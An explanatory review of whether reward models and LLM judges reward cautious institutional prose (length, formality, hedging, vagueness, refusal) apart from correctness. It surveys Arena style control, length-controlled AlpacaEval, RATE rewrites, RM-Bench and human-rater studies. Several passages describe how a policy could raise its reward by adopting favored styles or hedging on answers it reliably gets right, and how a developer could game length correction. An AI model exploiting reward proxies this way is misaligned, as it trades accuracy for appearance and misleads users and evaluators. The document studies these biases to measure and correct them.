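# Do reward models favor cautious institutional prose independent of accuracy?

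## What would it mean for a reward model to favor cautious institutional prose?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer by predicting how much people would prefer it. Developers train one on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language models that the public talks to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI established the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

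Reward models learn to score answers from people's choices, so the scores reflect whatever influenced those choices, including accuracy and style. Cautious institutional prose is a style that combines formal register, length, visible structure, general claims, qualifications and a reluctance to commit. It is common in corporate statements and official guidance. A reward model that gave higher scores for this style itself would push language models toward it, whether or not their answers became more accurate.

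### How choices become scores

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater chose. For the prompt "Is glass a slow-flowing liquid?", a rater might choose between an answer that says yes and one that says no. The label records the choice but usually not the reason for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgments under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the label often shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. Rating scales don't isolate correctness either. One that Lambert gives as an illustration uses a single number and reserves the top mark for answers that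 are correct, clear and notably helpful.

To learn from these labels, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number, r. They fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer that glass is a solid and 0.5 to the answer that it is a liquid. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 82% of the time. The training loss, −log P, is 0.20 if the rater chose that answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the other, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference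 matters, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the reward model a proxy and points out that it must infer one scalar explanation from many comparisons, which don't fully determine that explanation outside the cases they cover. A style bias could therefore arise without anyone intending it. If the better-informed answers in a dataset also tend to be more formal, then "people like correct answers" and "people like formal answers" fit the labels about equally well, and the reward model may use both.

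### How scores shape what a model writes

During training, the language model, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If formal answers score slightly higher, each of many small updates will make formal wording slightly more likely, even if nobody programmed that preference.

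A reward model can also affect what users read without being used to train the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a preference in the reward model affects which answer users see.

RLHF is only one part of how developers now train language models. For mathematics and code, they also reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, and polished writing doesn't raise that reward. Reward models matter most for prompts without such a check, which include much of what people ask.

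### Language models as judges

Like a reward model, an LLM judge evaluates answers, but it is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. A reward model usually returns only a number for each answer, which doesn't show the reasons for the score. A judge receives written instructions and replies in words, often explaining its verdict.

A developer can tell the judge to ignore style, but that may not solve the problem. A well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, contains a similar instruction not to let the length or order of the answers influence the decision. But the same prompt, which Lambert reprints, also lists "depth" and "level of detail" as factors to consider, and it isn't obvious how to credit those while giving no weight to length.

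Besides using judges for evaluation, developers use them to label preference data in place of people, partly because of the price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. That bias matters for a question about style because, unlike noise, a consistent stylistic bias doesn't tend to average out over a large dataset. Developers have also begun to train policies on scores from language models that grade answers against a checklist written for each prompt. A judge's stylistic bias can then affect a policy without a separate reward model.

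### The parts of the style

Cautious institutional prose has several features that can vary separately. A reward model could raise the score for one feature and lower it for another, so a single conclusion about the whole style might be wrong about every feature. The sentences below illustrate each feature using the glass question.

| Component | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Length | "Glass is a solid at room temperature, which is to say that under everyday conditions it is solid and not liquid." |
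| Visible structure | A heading, "State of glass", above two bullet points: "solid at room temperature" and "no noticeable flow" |
| Formal or technical register | "At ambient temperature, glass constitutes an amorphous solid." |
| Appeal to authority | "Materials scientists agree that glass is a solid." |
| Vagueness | "Glass has a range of properties that influence its behavior over time." |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think glass is a solid." |
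| Refusal | "I can't advise on this. Please consult a qualified specialist." |

Hedges and vagueness are easy to confuse because both sound careful. A hedge expresses how sure the writer is, while vagueness leaves out specific content. The hedged sentence in the table still makes a claim that readers can check in a physics textbook. The vague sentence expresses no doubt, but no measurement of glass could refute it.

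Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest that vague answers might do well because raters have trouble catching errors in them and so penalize them less. They offer this as a possible cause and do not test it directly. Their example is an answer about exercise. The specific version says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

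An evasive answer avoids a question the model could have answered. The most obvious way to do this is to refuse, but a model can also refer the reader to a specialist or reply entirely in generalities. A vague answer is evasive only if it says nothing specific, and a hedged answer is not evasive if it goes on to answer the question.

The features of cautious institutional prose tend to occur together in real text, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected a score. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example with two answers about research on clarification questions. A preference model picked the vague answer, while the human majority picked the specific one. The vague answer also organized its topics under labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories". The researchers meant to vary vagueness, but the labels could have contributed to the model's preference in this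 pair.

### What "independent of accuracy" means

The glass question has a correct answer and a wrong one that many people believe. In a Penn State account, the materials scientist John Mauro describes glass as having a liquid-like atomic structure but responding mechanically as a solid. Zanotto's *Do cathedral glasses flow?* traces the popular belief that glass flows largely to stories that medieval cathedral windows are thicker at the bottom, and calculates that window glass could flow at ordinary temperatures only over extremely long periods. Mauro later estimated that medieval window glass flows about one nanometer in a billion years.

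Four short answers combine the two verdicts with two manners of writing.

| | Plain | Institutional |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "No. Glass is a solid at room temperature. It does not flow enough to change the shape of a window." | "The classification of glass has attracted considerable expert attention. While a number of factors may bear on the question, the prevailing view is that glass constitutes an amorphous solid under ambient conditions, and that any flow remains negligible in practical terms." |
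| **Wrong** | "Yes. Glass is a liquid at room temperature. It flows enough to change the shape of a window." | "The classification of glass has attracted considerable expert attention. While a number of factors may bear on the question, the prevailing view is that glass constitutes a highly viscous liquid under ambient conditions, and that its gradual flow remains visible in historic windows." |

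Both correct answers leave the reader with the same belief about glass. If the institutional one scores higher, the reward model has a stylistic preference, but in that comparison the preference doesn't favor a less accurate answer. The same is true of a gap between the two wrong answers. Comparing the plain correct answer with the plain wrong one tests whether the reward model can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when both are written in the same style.

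It would be damaging if a reward model scored a wrong answer in institutional prose above a correct answer in plain prose. If the same model scores the correct answer higher when both are in plain prose, style has overridden correctness. A model averse to the style would instead score a plain wrong answer above an institutional correct one.

Suppose that institutional style adds a fixed bonus to the earlier scores of 2.0 for the plain correct answer and 0.5 for the plain wrong one, though real reward models may not behave this simply. With a bonus of 1.0, the institutional wrong answer gets 1.5 and still loses to the plain correct one. With a bonus of 2.0, it gets 2.5 and wins, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 62% of people would prefer it. The ranking flips once the bonus exceeds the difference between the scores of the plain correct and plain wrong answers. A bonus that is harmless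 on an easy question can therefore flip the ranking on a hard one, where the reward model scores the correct answer only slightly above a plausible mistake.

A bonus too small to lift the wrong institutional answer above the correct plain one still affects training. The correct institutional answer scores highest of the four at any positive bonus, so a policy that already answers the glass question correctly can raise its reward by adopting the institutional style.

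Researchers do not quite agree on what an unbiased score would look like. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose that length should make no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer win. Taken strictly, this means that any gap in reward between the two correct glass answers is bias if it is due to length. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare how often a model favors a feature with how often people do, and they consider a gap in reward acceptable if people share the preference. The two standards give different results when people do like a feature, and whether the model's preference should then count as bias depends largely on whether people have good reason for theirs.

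Vagueness doesn't fit neatly under either standard. Strictly defined, a style bias is a change in score caused by how an answer is written when its correctness and content stay the same, but making an answer vaguer removes content. The institutional answers above had to keep a definite claim about glass so that their accuracy could be compared.

### When the preference is legitimate

People sometimes do have good reason to prefer this style. A numbered list helps someone who has to follow steps in order, and in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly chose the structured versions, as the reward models did. A physics student learns more from "amorphous solid" than from "solid." An appeal to authority is useful if it names an authority the reader can check. Lambert defends style in general by arguing that it is closely tied to the information itself. He also notes that longer answers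 can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. That is a weaker defense, because an answer can feel thorough without being so.

It is harder to find a similar defense of vagueness. A writer who lacks the specifics can say so, and that is a hedge.

Hedges are right when the answer is doubtful, and Fein and colleagues turn this into a ranking. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for the same answer with an expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For a task that the reward model is competent to judge, the scores should satisfy

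r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A reward model should score "Glass is a solid" highest and "Glass is a liquid" lowest. The hedged versions should fall between them, with the hedged "solid" above the hedged "liquid". Hedging should therefore lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

The ranking also determines when hedging would raise a policy's expected reward. Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is right, d the reward it loses by hedging on a right answer, and g the reward it gains by hedging on a wrong one. Hedging changes the expected reward by (1 − p)g − pd, which is positive when p is below g / (g + d). If g and d are equal, hedging raises the expected reward when the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If g is three times d, the threshold is 75%. If the reward model penalizes hedging even on wrong answers, g is negative and hedging never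 helps, however low p is. If it rewards hedging even on right answers, d is negative, and a policy could gain reward by expressing doubt about answers it reliably gets right.

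## How can a preference for style be separated from a preference for accuracy?

To test whether a reward model rewards institutional style itself, researchers have to compare its scores for answers in different styles. Style is hard to isolate in existing answers, because formal ones also tend to differ from plain ones in accuracy, completeness and topic. Methods range from tabulating scores for existing answers to writing new ones in which correctness and style vary independently.

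### Correlating scores with a feature

The simplest method, comparing the average rewards of answers labeled formal or plain, can make a preference for accuracy look like a preference for formality. Suppose a reward model ignores style and gives 2.0 to every correct answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. If 80% of the formal answers are correct and 40% of the plain ones are, the formal answers average 1.7 and the plain ones 1.1. The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from accuracy, and collecting more answers of the same kind would only measure it more precisely. If the formal answers were more often wrong, the same comparison could hide a real preference for formality.

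Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They inserted typos only into reviews that started with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward, but typos lower the reward, so a comparison of averages showed a false penalty for starting with a vowel. The penalty grew as they added more typos.

Comparing only correct answers would help, but two correct answers can still differ in how much they explain or how well they fit the question.

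### Adjusting for style with regression

Regression tries to estimate the effect of style and the quality of the answers at the same time. Its best-known use is on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength β. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

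P(A's answer beats B's) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, which can be length, headers, bold text or lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. Fitting the equation to the votes gives a γ for each feature, which measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes, and a style-adjusted β for each model. Length had by far the largest γ. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

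Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to an LLM judge. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate recalculated with the length term set to zero. If the other terms add up to −0.4 and length contributes 0.8, the model wins 60% of the time before the correction and 40% after.

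Correcting for length made AlpacaEval harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or verbose, its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the corrected test predicts people's votes, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because style also affects those votes.

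Neither equation contains a term for correctness. A model's β is an average over all its answers, so if its longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Setting the length term to zero would then remove some of the effect of quality from the model's score.

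Length control also requires some long and some short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model always writes at length, the data can't show how well its short answers would do. A developer could also exploit the correction by truncating the model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to the answers' short length and raise the model's adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this.

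Regression also adjusts only for the features it includes. In April 2025, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as classified by a language model, to its list. Answers in a neutral tone, which is the usual tone of institutional prose, lost to every tone except negative. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as another possible feature, and one could add hedges too. Without a term for vagueness, any effect of vague wording on votes is included in β and mistaken for quality.

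These methods remain in use in 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added terms in May 2026 for two other biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same organization that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. According to the same log, Arena found in August 2025 that style effects in search differed from those in ordinary chat, and it went back to the unadjusted formula for search while it studied them. A coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another. The version of length-controlled AlpacaEval published by Dubois and colleagues uses GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, as both baseline and judge.

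### Rewriting the same answer

A researcher can change a single feature of an answer and compare the two versions, rather than adjust for the differences between two separate answers. The original and the changed version form a counterfactual pair. The average difference in reward across many pairs estimates the feature's causal effect on reward.

Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the text, with an instruction to change one feature and nothing else, but models don't follow this perfectly. Reber and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. One of their reviews began with "It", was full of typos and had a reward of −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, and the new version began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The 2.0-point increase looks like an effect of the first letter,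 but it came from correcting the typos.

The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) solves this problem by rewriting the text a second time and comparing the two rewrites. Here, GPT-4o turned the clean version back into one that began with "It". The typos did not come back, and the reward was again −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is therefore zero, which is the right answer.

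To see why this works, suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, S and E. S equals S₁ when the feature under study is present and S₀ when it is absent. E depends on everything else that rewriting might change, such as spelling.

| Text | Feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | present | S₁ + E₀ |
| Rewrite | absent | S₀ + E₁ |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | present | S₁ + E₂ |

Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives (S₁ − S₀) + (E₀ − E₁). The second bracket is the error, and it can be large because a person wrote the original and a language model wrote the rewrite. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the score of a second rewrite, made from the first, gives (S₁ − S₀) + (E₂ − E₁). Both texts have now been through the language model, so if it makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, E₁ and E₂ are equal on average. The error then cancels over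 many pairs, though not necessarily in each one.

In the typo experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as they added more. For real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages.

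The cancellation assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, a typo lowered the reward more in formal prose than in casual prose. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased when both assumptions hold. They also note that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so someone still has to read the texts and judge.

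The first assumption is especially hard to meet for vagueness. A language model can make "Glass flows about a nanometer in a billion years" vague by writing "Glass flows extremely slowly." When asked to make that specific again, it has to supply a number. If the number is wrong, the second rewrite has added a kind of error that the first could not.

The effect can also depend on the original style of the answers. Making plain answers formal may raise their reward more than making formal answers plain lowers it, and RATE estimates each effect separately. The first estimate is more relevant for a policy that currently writes plainly, because it estimates how much reward the policy would gain by writing formally.

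### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues made their counterfactual pairs with RATE and then collected human choices on the same pairs. They summarize the results with two rates. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model gives the styled version the higher score and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the three human raters prefer the styled version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

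miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The skew rate is how often the model prefers the styled version, and one can calculate the same rate for people. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "miscalibration" usually means a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.)

Equal skew rates don't imply agreement on individual pairs. In the ten pairs below, S means the styled version was chosen and P means the plain one was.

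| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | S | S | S | S | S | S | P | P | P | P |
| Human majority | P | P | P | P | S | S | S | S | S | S |

The model and the people both choose the styled version six times, so both skew rates are 60%. They agree only on pairs 5 and 6, so the miscalibration rate is 80%. It can't be higher with these skew rates, because two sets of six pairs out of ten must share at least two. If people had chosen the styled version in pairs 1 to 6, the skew rates would still be 60% but the miscalibration rate would be zero. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, the model and the people would disagree on 48% of pairs on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues report miscalibration rates above 50% for vague and technical wording, which is about what one would expect from a model whose choices had little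 to do with people's.

Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings. Suppose that for every pair, 60% of all possible raters would prefer the styled version. A majority of three raters drawn at random will then prefer it about 65% of the time, so a reward model that always matched the majority of all possible raters would still have a miscalibration rate of about 35%. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a measured skew rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

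Both rates count a difference of 0.01 in reward the same as a difference of 3. Neither shows whether the preference is strong enough to make a wrong answer outscore a correct one. Testing that requires pairs that also differ in correctness.

### Crossing correctness with style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied both accuracy and style. For each prompt, they prepared a correct answer and a wrong one, each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions or automated tests to pick a correct one and a wrong one.

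Comparing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three settings.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct answer gets the higher reward. In the normal setting, the two answers share a style. In the hard setting, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so a reward model that favors those features ranks the pair correctly only if correctness raises the reward by more than style does.

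In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a sentence that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

The reward model with the best average score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Guessing would get 50%. In the hard setting, its accuracy was only 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, far below chance, so the more elaborate wrong answer usually won. The hard setting is only harder for models that favor length and formatting. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct got 57.5% in the easy setting and 69.4% in the hard one, which suggests that it favors shorter or plainer answers.

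The hard setting is still difficult for small open reward models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before any correction, the models' accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0% and averaged 52.5%.

RM-Bench doesn't isolate style completely. Liu, Yao and colleagues made the concise answers by having GPT-4o summarize the detailed ones, so the short versions also contain less information. In the chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so even the "normal" comparisons are not equal in length. A third of the prompts are about safety, where "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The overall averages therefore mix accuracy with judgments about when to refuse.

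*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) used a simpler version of the idea on LLM judges. It took questions with objectively correct answers and had a language model rewrite only the wrong answer to exploit a suspected bias. The average error rate of seven judges rose by 6.9 percentage points. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the paper kept every bias that raised a judge's error rate at all and then averaged the increases on the same test questions. The experiment also can't show whether the same style would have helped a correct answer just as much, because it left the correct answers unchanged.

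### When a rewrite changes more than the style

The most basic threat to all rewriting studies is that the new version may make different claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate added length with an answer saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, introduces a technical term (cortisol), and qualifies the benefits as ones people "may experience". If a reward model preferred the longer version, length would be only one of several possible reasons.

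For most features, a careful check of both versions can limit this problem, but making an answer vague always removes content. A test can account for this by comparing the vague answer with two specific ones, one correct and one wrong. A reward model could reasonably rank "Glass flows extremely slowly" above a specific but false flow rate, but ranking it above the correct rate would suggest a preference for vagueness that accuracy can't explain, provided the reader had a use for the number.

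Using the same language model for several jobs can also bias the results. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o generated the answers and was also one of the judges. Rewriting twice helps a little because GPT-4o wrote both members of each pair, so a general bias toward its own prose should cancel out. But if GPT-4o's version of formal writing is unusual, it may favor that version when it judges. Using a different model for each job would reduce this risk, and human-written examples would test for it.

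The prompts are also narrow. For length, structure and technical wording, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. To test vagueness, they used only questions about research on language processing, where readers have an unusually strong need for specifics. The typo experiment used film reviews. People are more likely to meet institutional prose in answers about medicine, law or public policy. Arena found that style has different effects in search, so results from one kind of prompt may not carry over to another.

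### Testing the whole style at once

Studies of single features can't settle whether reward models favor cautious institutional prose, because one feature's effect may depend on the others. Readers might see a hedge as ignorance in a short, casual answer but as diligence in a long, formal one, and a reward model could learn that difference from their choices.

A factorial experiment would test this by varying several features together. With two levels each of correctness, register, length and hedging, every question would need 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of its answer. For 200 questions, that makes 3,200 texts. Let C, F, L and H be 1 when an answer is correct, formal, long or hedged, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a version of the answer to question q is then

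r = μ_q + aC + bF + cL + dH + interactions + error

Here μ_q allows for some questions getting higher rewards than others. The interactions are extra terms for combinations, such as F × H for answers that are both formal and hedged.

Suppose that, for a wrong answer, formality alone adds 0.4 to the reward, length alone adds 0.3 and hedging alone subtracts 0.5, for a total gain of 0.2. Suppose also that a correct plain answer scores 0.8 more than a wrong plain one. The separate effects would then suggest that a wrong answer in this style still scores below a correct plain one. But if combining all three features actually raised the wrong answer's score by 0.9, it would score above the correct plain answer. The additional 0.7 would come from interactions between the features, which a study that varies one feature at a time can't detect.

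The C × H term helps test whether a reward model follows the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed, in which hedging raises the reward only for wrong answers. For short and plain answers, that ranking requires d to be positive and the sum of d and the C × H coefficient to be negative. If d and the sum are both negative, the reward model penalizes hedging in these answers regardless of accuracy.

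RM-Bench uses part of this design. It crosses correctness with length and Markdown, but it has no short answers with Markdown, so it can't show whether formatting has the same effect on short answers as on long ones. It also doesn't vary register or hedging separately.

All 16 versions, including the plainest, should go through the same rewriting model, so that no comparison is between an original and a rewrite. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should then check that the eight versions meant to be correct still are, and that the eight wrong ones still contain the same error. Vagueness is best tested in the separate comparison of vague answers with correct and wrong specific ones.

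Scoring 3,200 texts with a reward model is easy, but asking people to compare them is much more work, since the sixteen versions for each question give 120 possible pairs, or 24,000 in all. A smaller study could concentrate on the two most important kinds of pair. Comparing the correct plain answer with the wrong institutional one would show whether style overrides accuracy for people as well as for the reward model. Comparing each plain answer with its own institutional version would show whether people like the style at all.

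## What do human raters reward?

Human raters tend to reward confidence and familiar wording, and they often mark down answers that express doubt. Their taste for formality varies with the setting. Cautious institutional prose is both formal and hedged, so raters may reward some of its features and penalize others. However, most of the evidence doesn't hold accuracy fixed, so some of the apparent dislike of hedging may be a dislike of worse answers.

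### Errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an answer could contain a mistake and still score well.

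The crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from other qualities. They marked answers that belonged to a different prompt as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the later judgments.

In the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", like someone unfamiliar with the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", like someone who knew it well. Two more were to use simple language, as if for a child, or "complex language, long words and technical terms". Including a baseline, the researchers collected 1,500 answers from five models. The tasks were how-to questions, product descriptions and news summaries.

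Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

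Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and about twice as many in the authoritative ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The 300 answers were spread over five conditions, so each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about six wrong answers against fourteen, which could be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on the authoritative answers is much harder to explain by chance. However, the researchers knew their own hypothesis, which may have affected what they counted as an error.

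Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer.

### Does assertiveness cause higher ratings?

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Overall quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Assertive wording may make people like an answer, but a good answer may also strike people as more assertive. The second explanation is made more plausible by the question, which asked crowdworkers how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, since good answers are often persuasive because of their quality.

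The hidden instructions partly solve this problem, because the researchers chose them before anyone rated the answers. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality ratings, while the authoritative and complex ones scored slightly above the baseline. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for the missing recipe without minding the admission of doubt. A hesitant product description could also get a low rating because it does a bad job of selling the product.

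The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well crowdworkers detect errors than about what they prefer. It compares their error judgments with a careful check of the same kind of answer, so changes in content matter less.

### When people rely on an answer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording alone by hiding the answer. They showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later.

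Players relied on plain statements, which don't mention confidence, almost as often (86% of the time) as on strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's" (89%). They relied on hedges 10% of the time. Milder wording fell in between. Players relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time and "I think it's" 44% of the time, compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Relying on an answer is different from preferring it. A hedge that stops someone from trusting a wrong answer is useful. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where players saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would end with zero. If Marvin hedged on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, a player who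 relied only on the unhedged answers could end with 25. Players in this version made the right choice 97% of the time, although Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants.

Misplaced confidence had a lasting effect. In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Marvin's wording then matched its accuracy again, but players made the right choice only 86% of the time. When Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers, players later made the right choice 98% of the time.

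*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that in conversation between people, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while hedged statements support more durable trust. People who label preference data usually don't find out later whether the answer they chose was right, so a confident wrong answer can win the comparison without later losing their trust.

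The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people play a similar game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a hedge may be a weaker sign that the speaker is unsure. Because each person played in both languages, differences between groups can't easily explain the result. A reward model trained on English speakers' choices might therefore learn a reaction to hedges that Japanese speakers don't share.

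### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues also searched four preference datasets for hedges and strengtheners. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers about 9% more often than answers with either. Raters disliked hedges, but they didn't prefer claims of certainty.

These differences are small. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so by these percentages raters chose about 47% of the hedged answers and 48% of the strengthened ones, against 50% overall. A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more clearly, but such a small imbalance in the labels isn't enough on its own to show that raters dislike the wording.

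The counts also don't measure accuracy. A model may hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, so raters could be rejecting hedged answers for their mistakes. The name of one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, suggests that some of the labels did not come from people.

### Finding preferences without choosing them in advance

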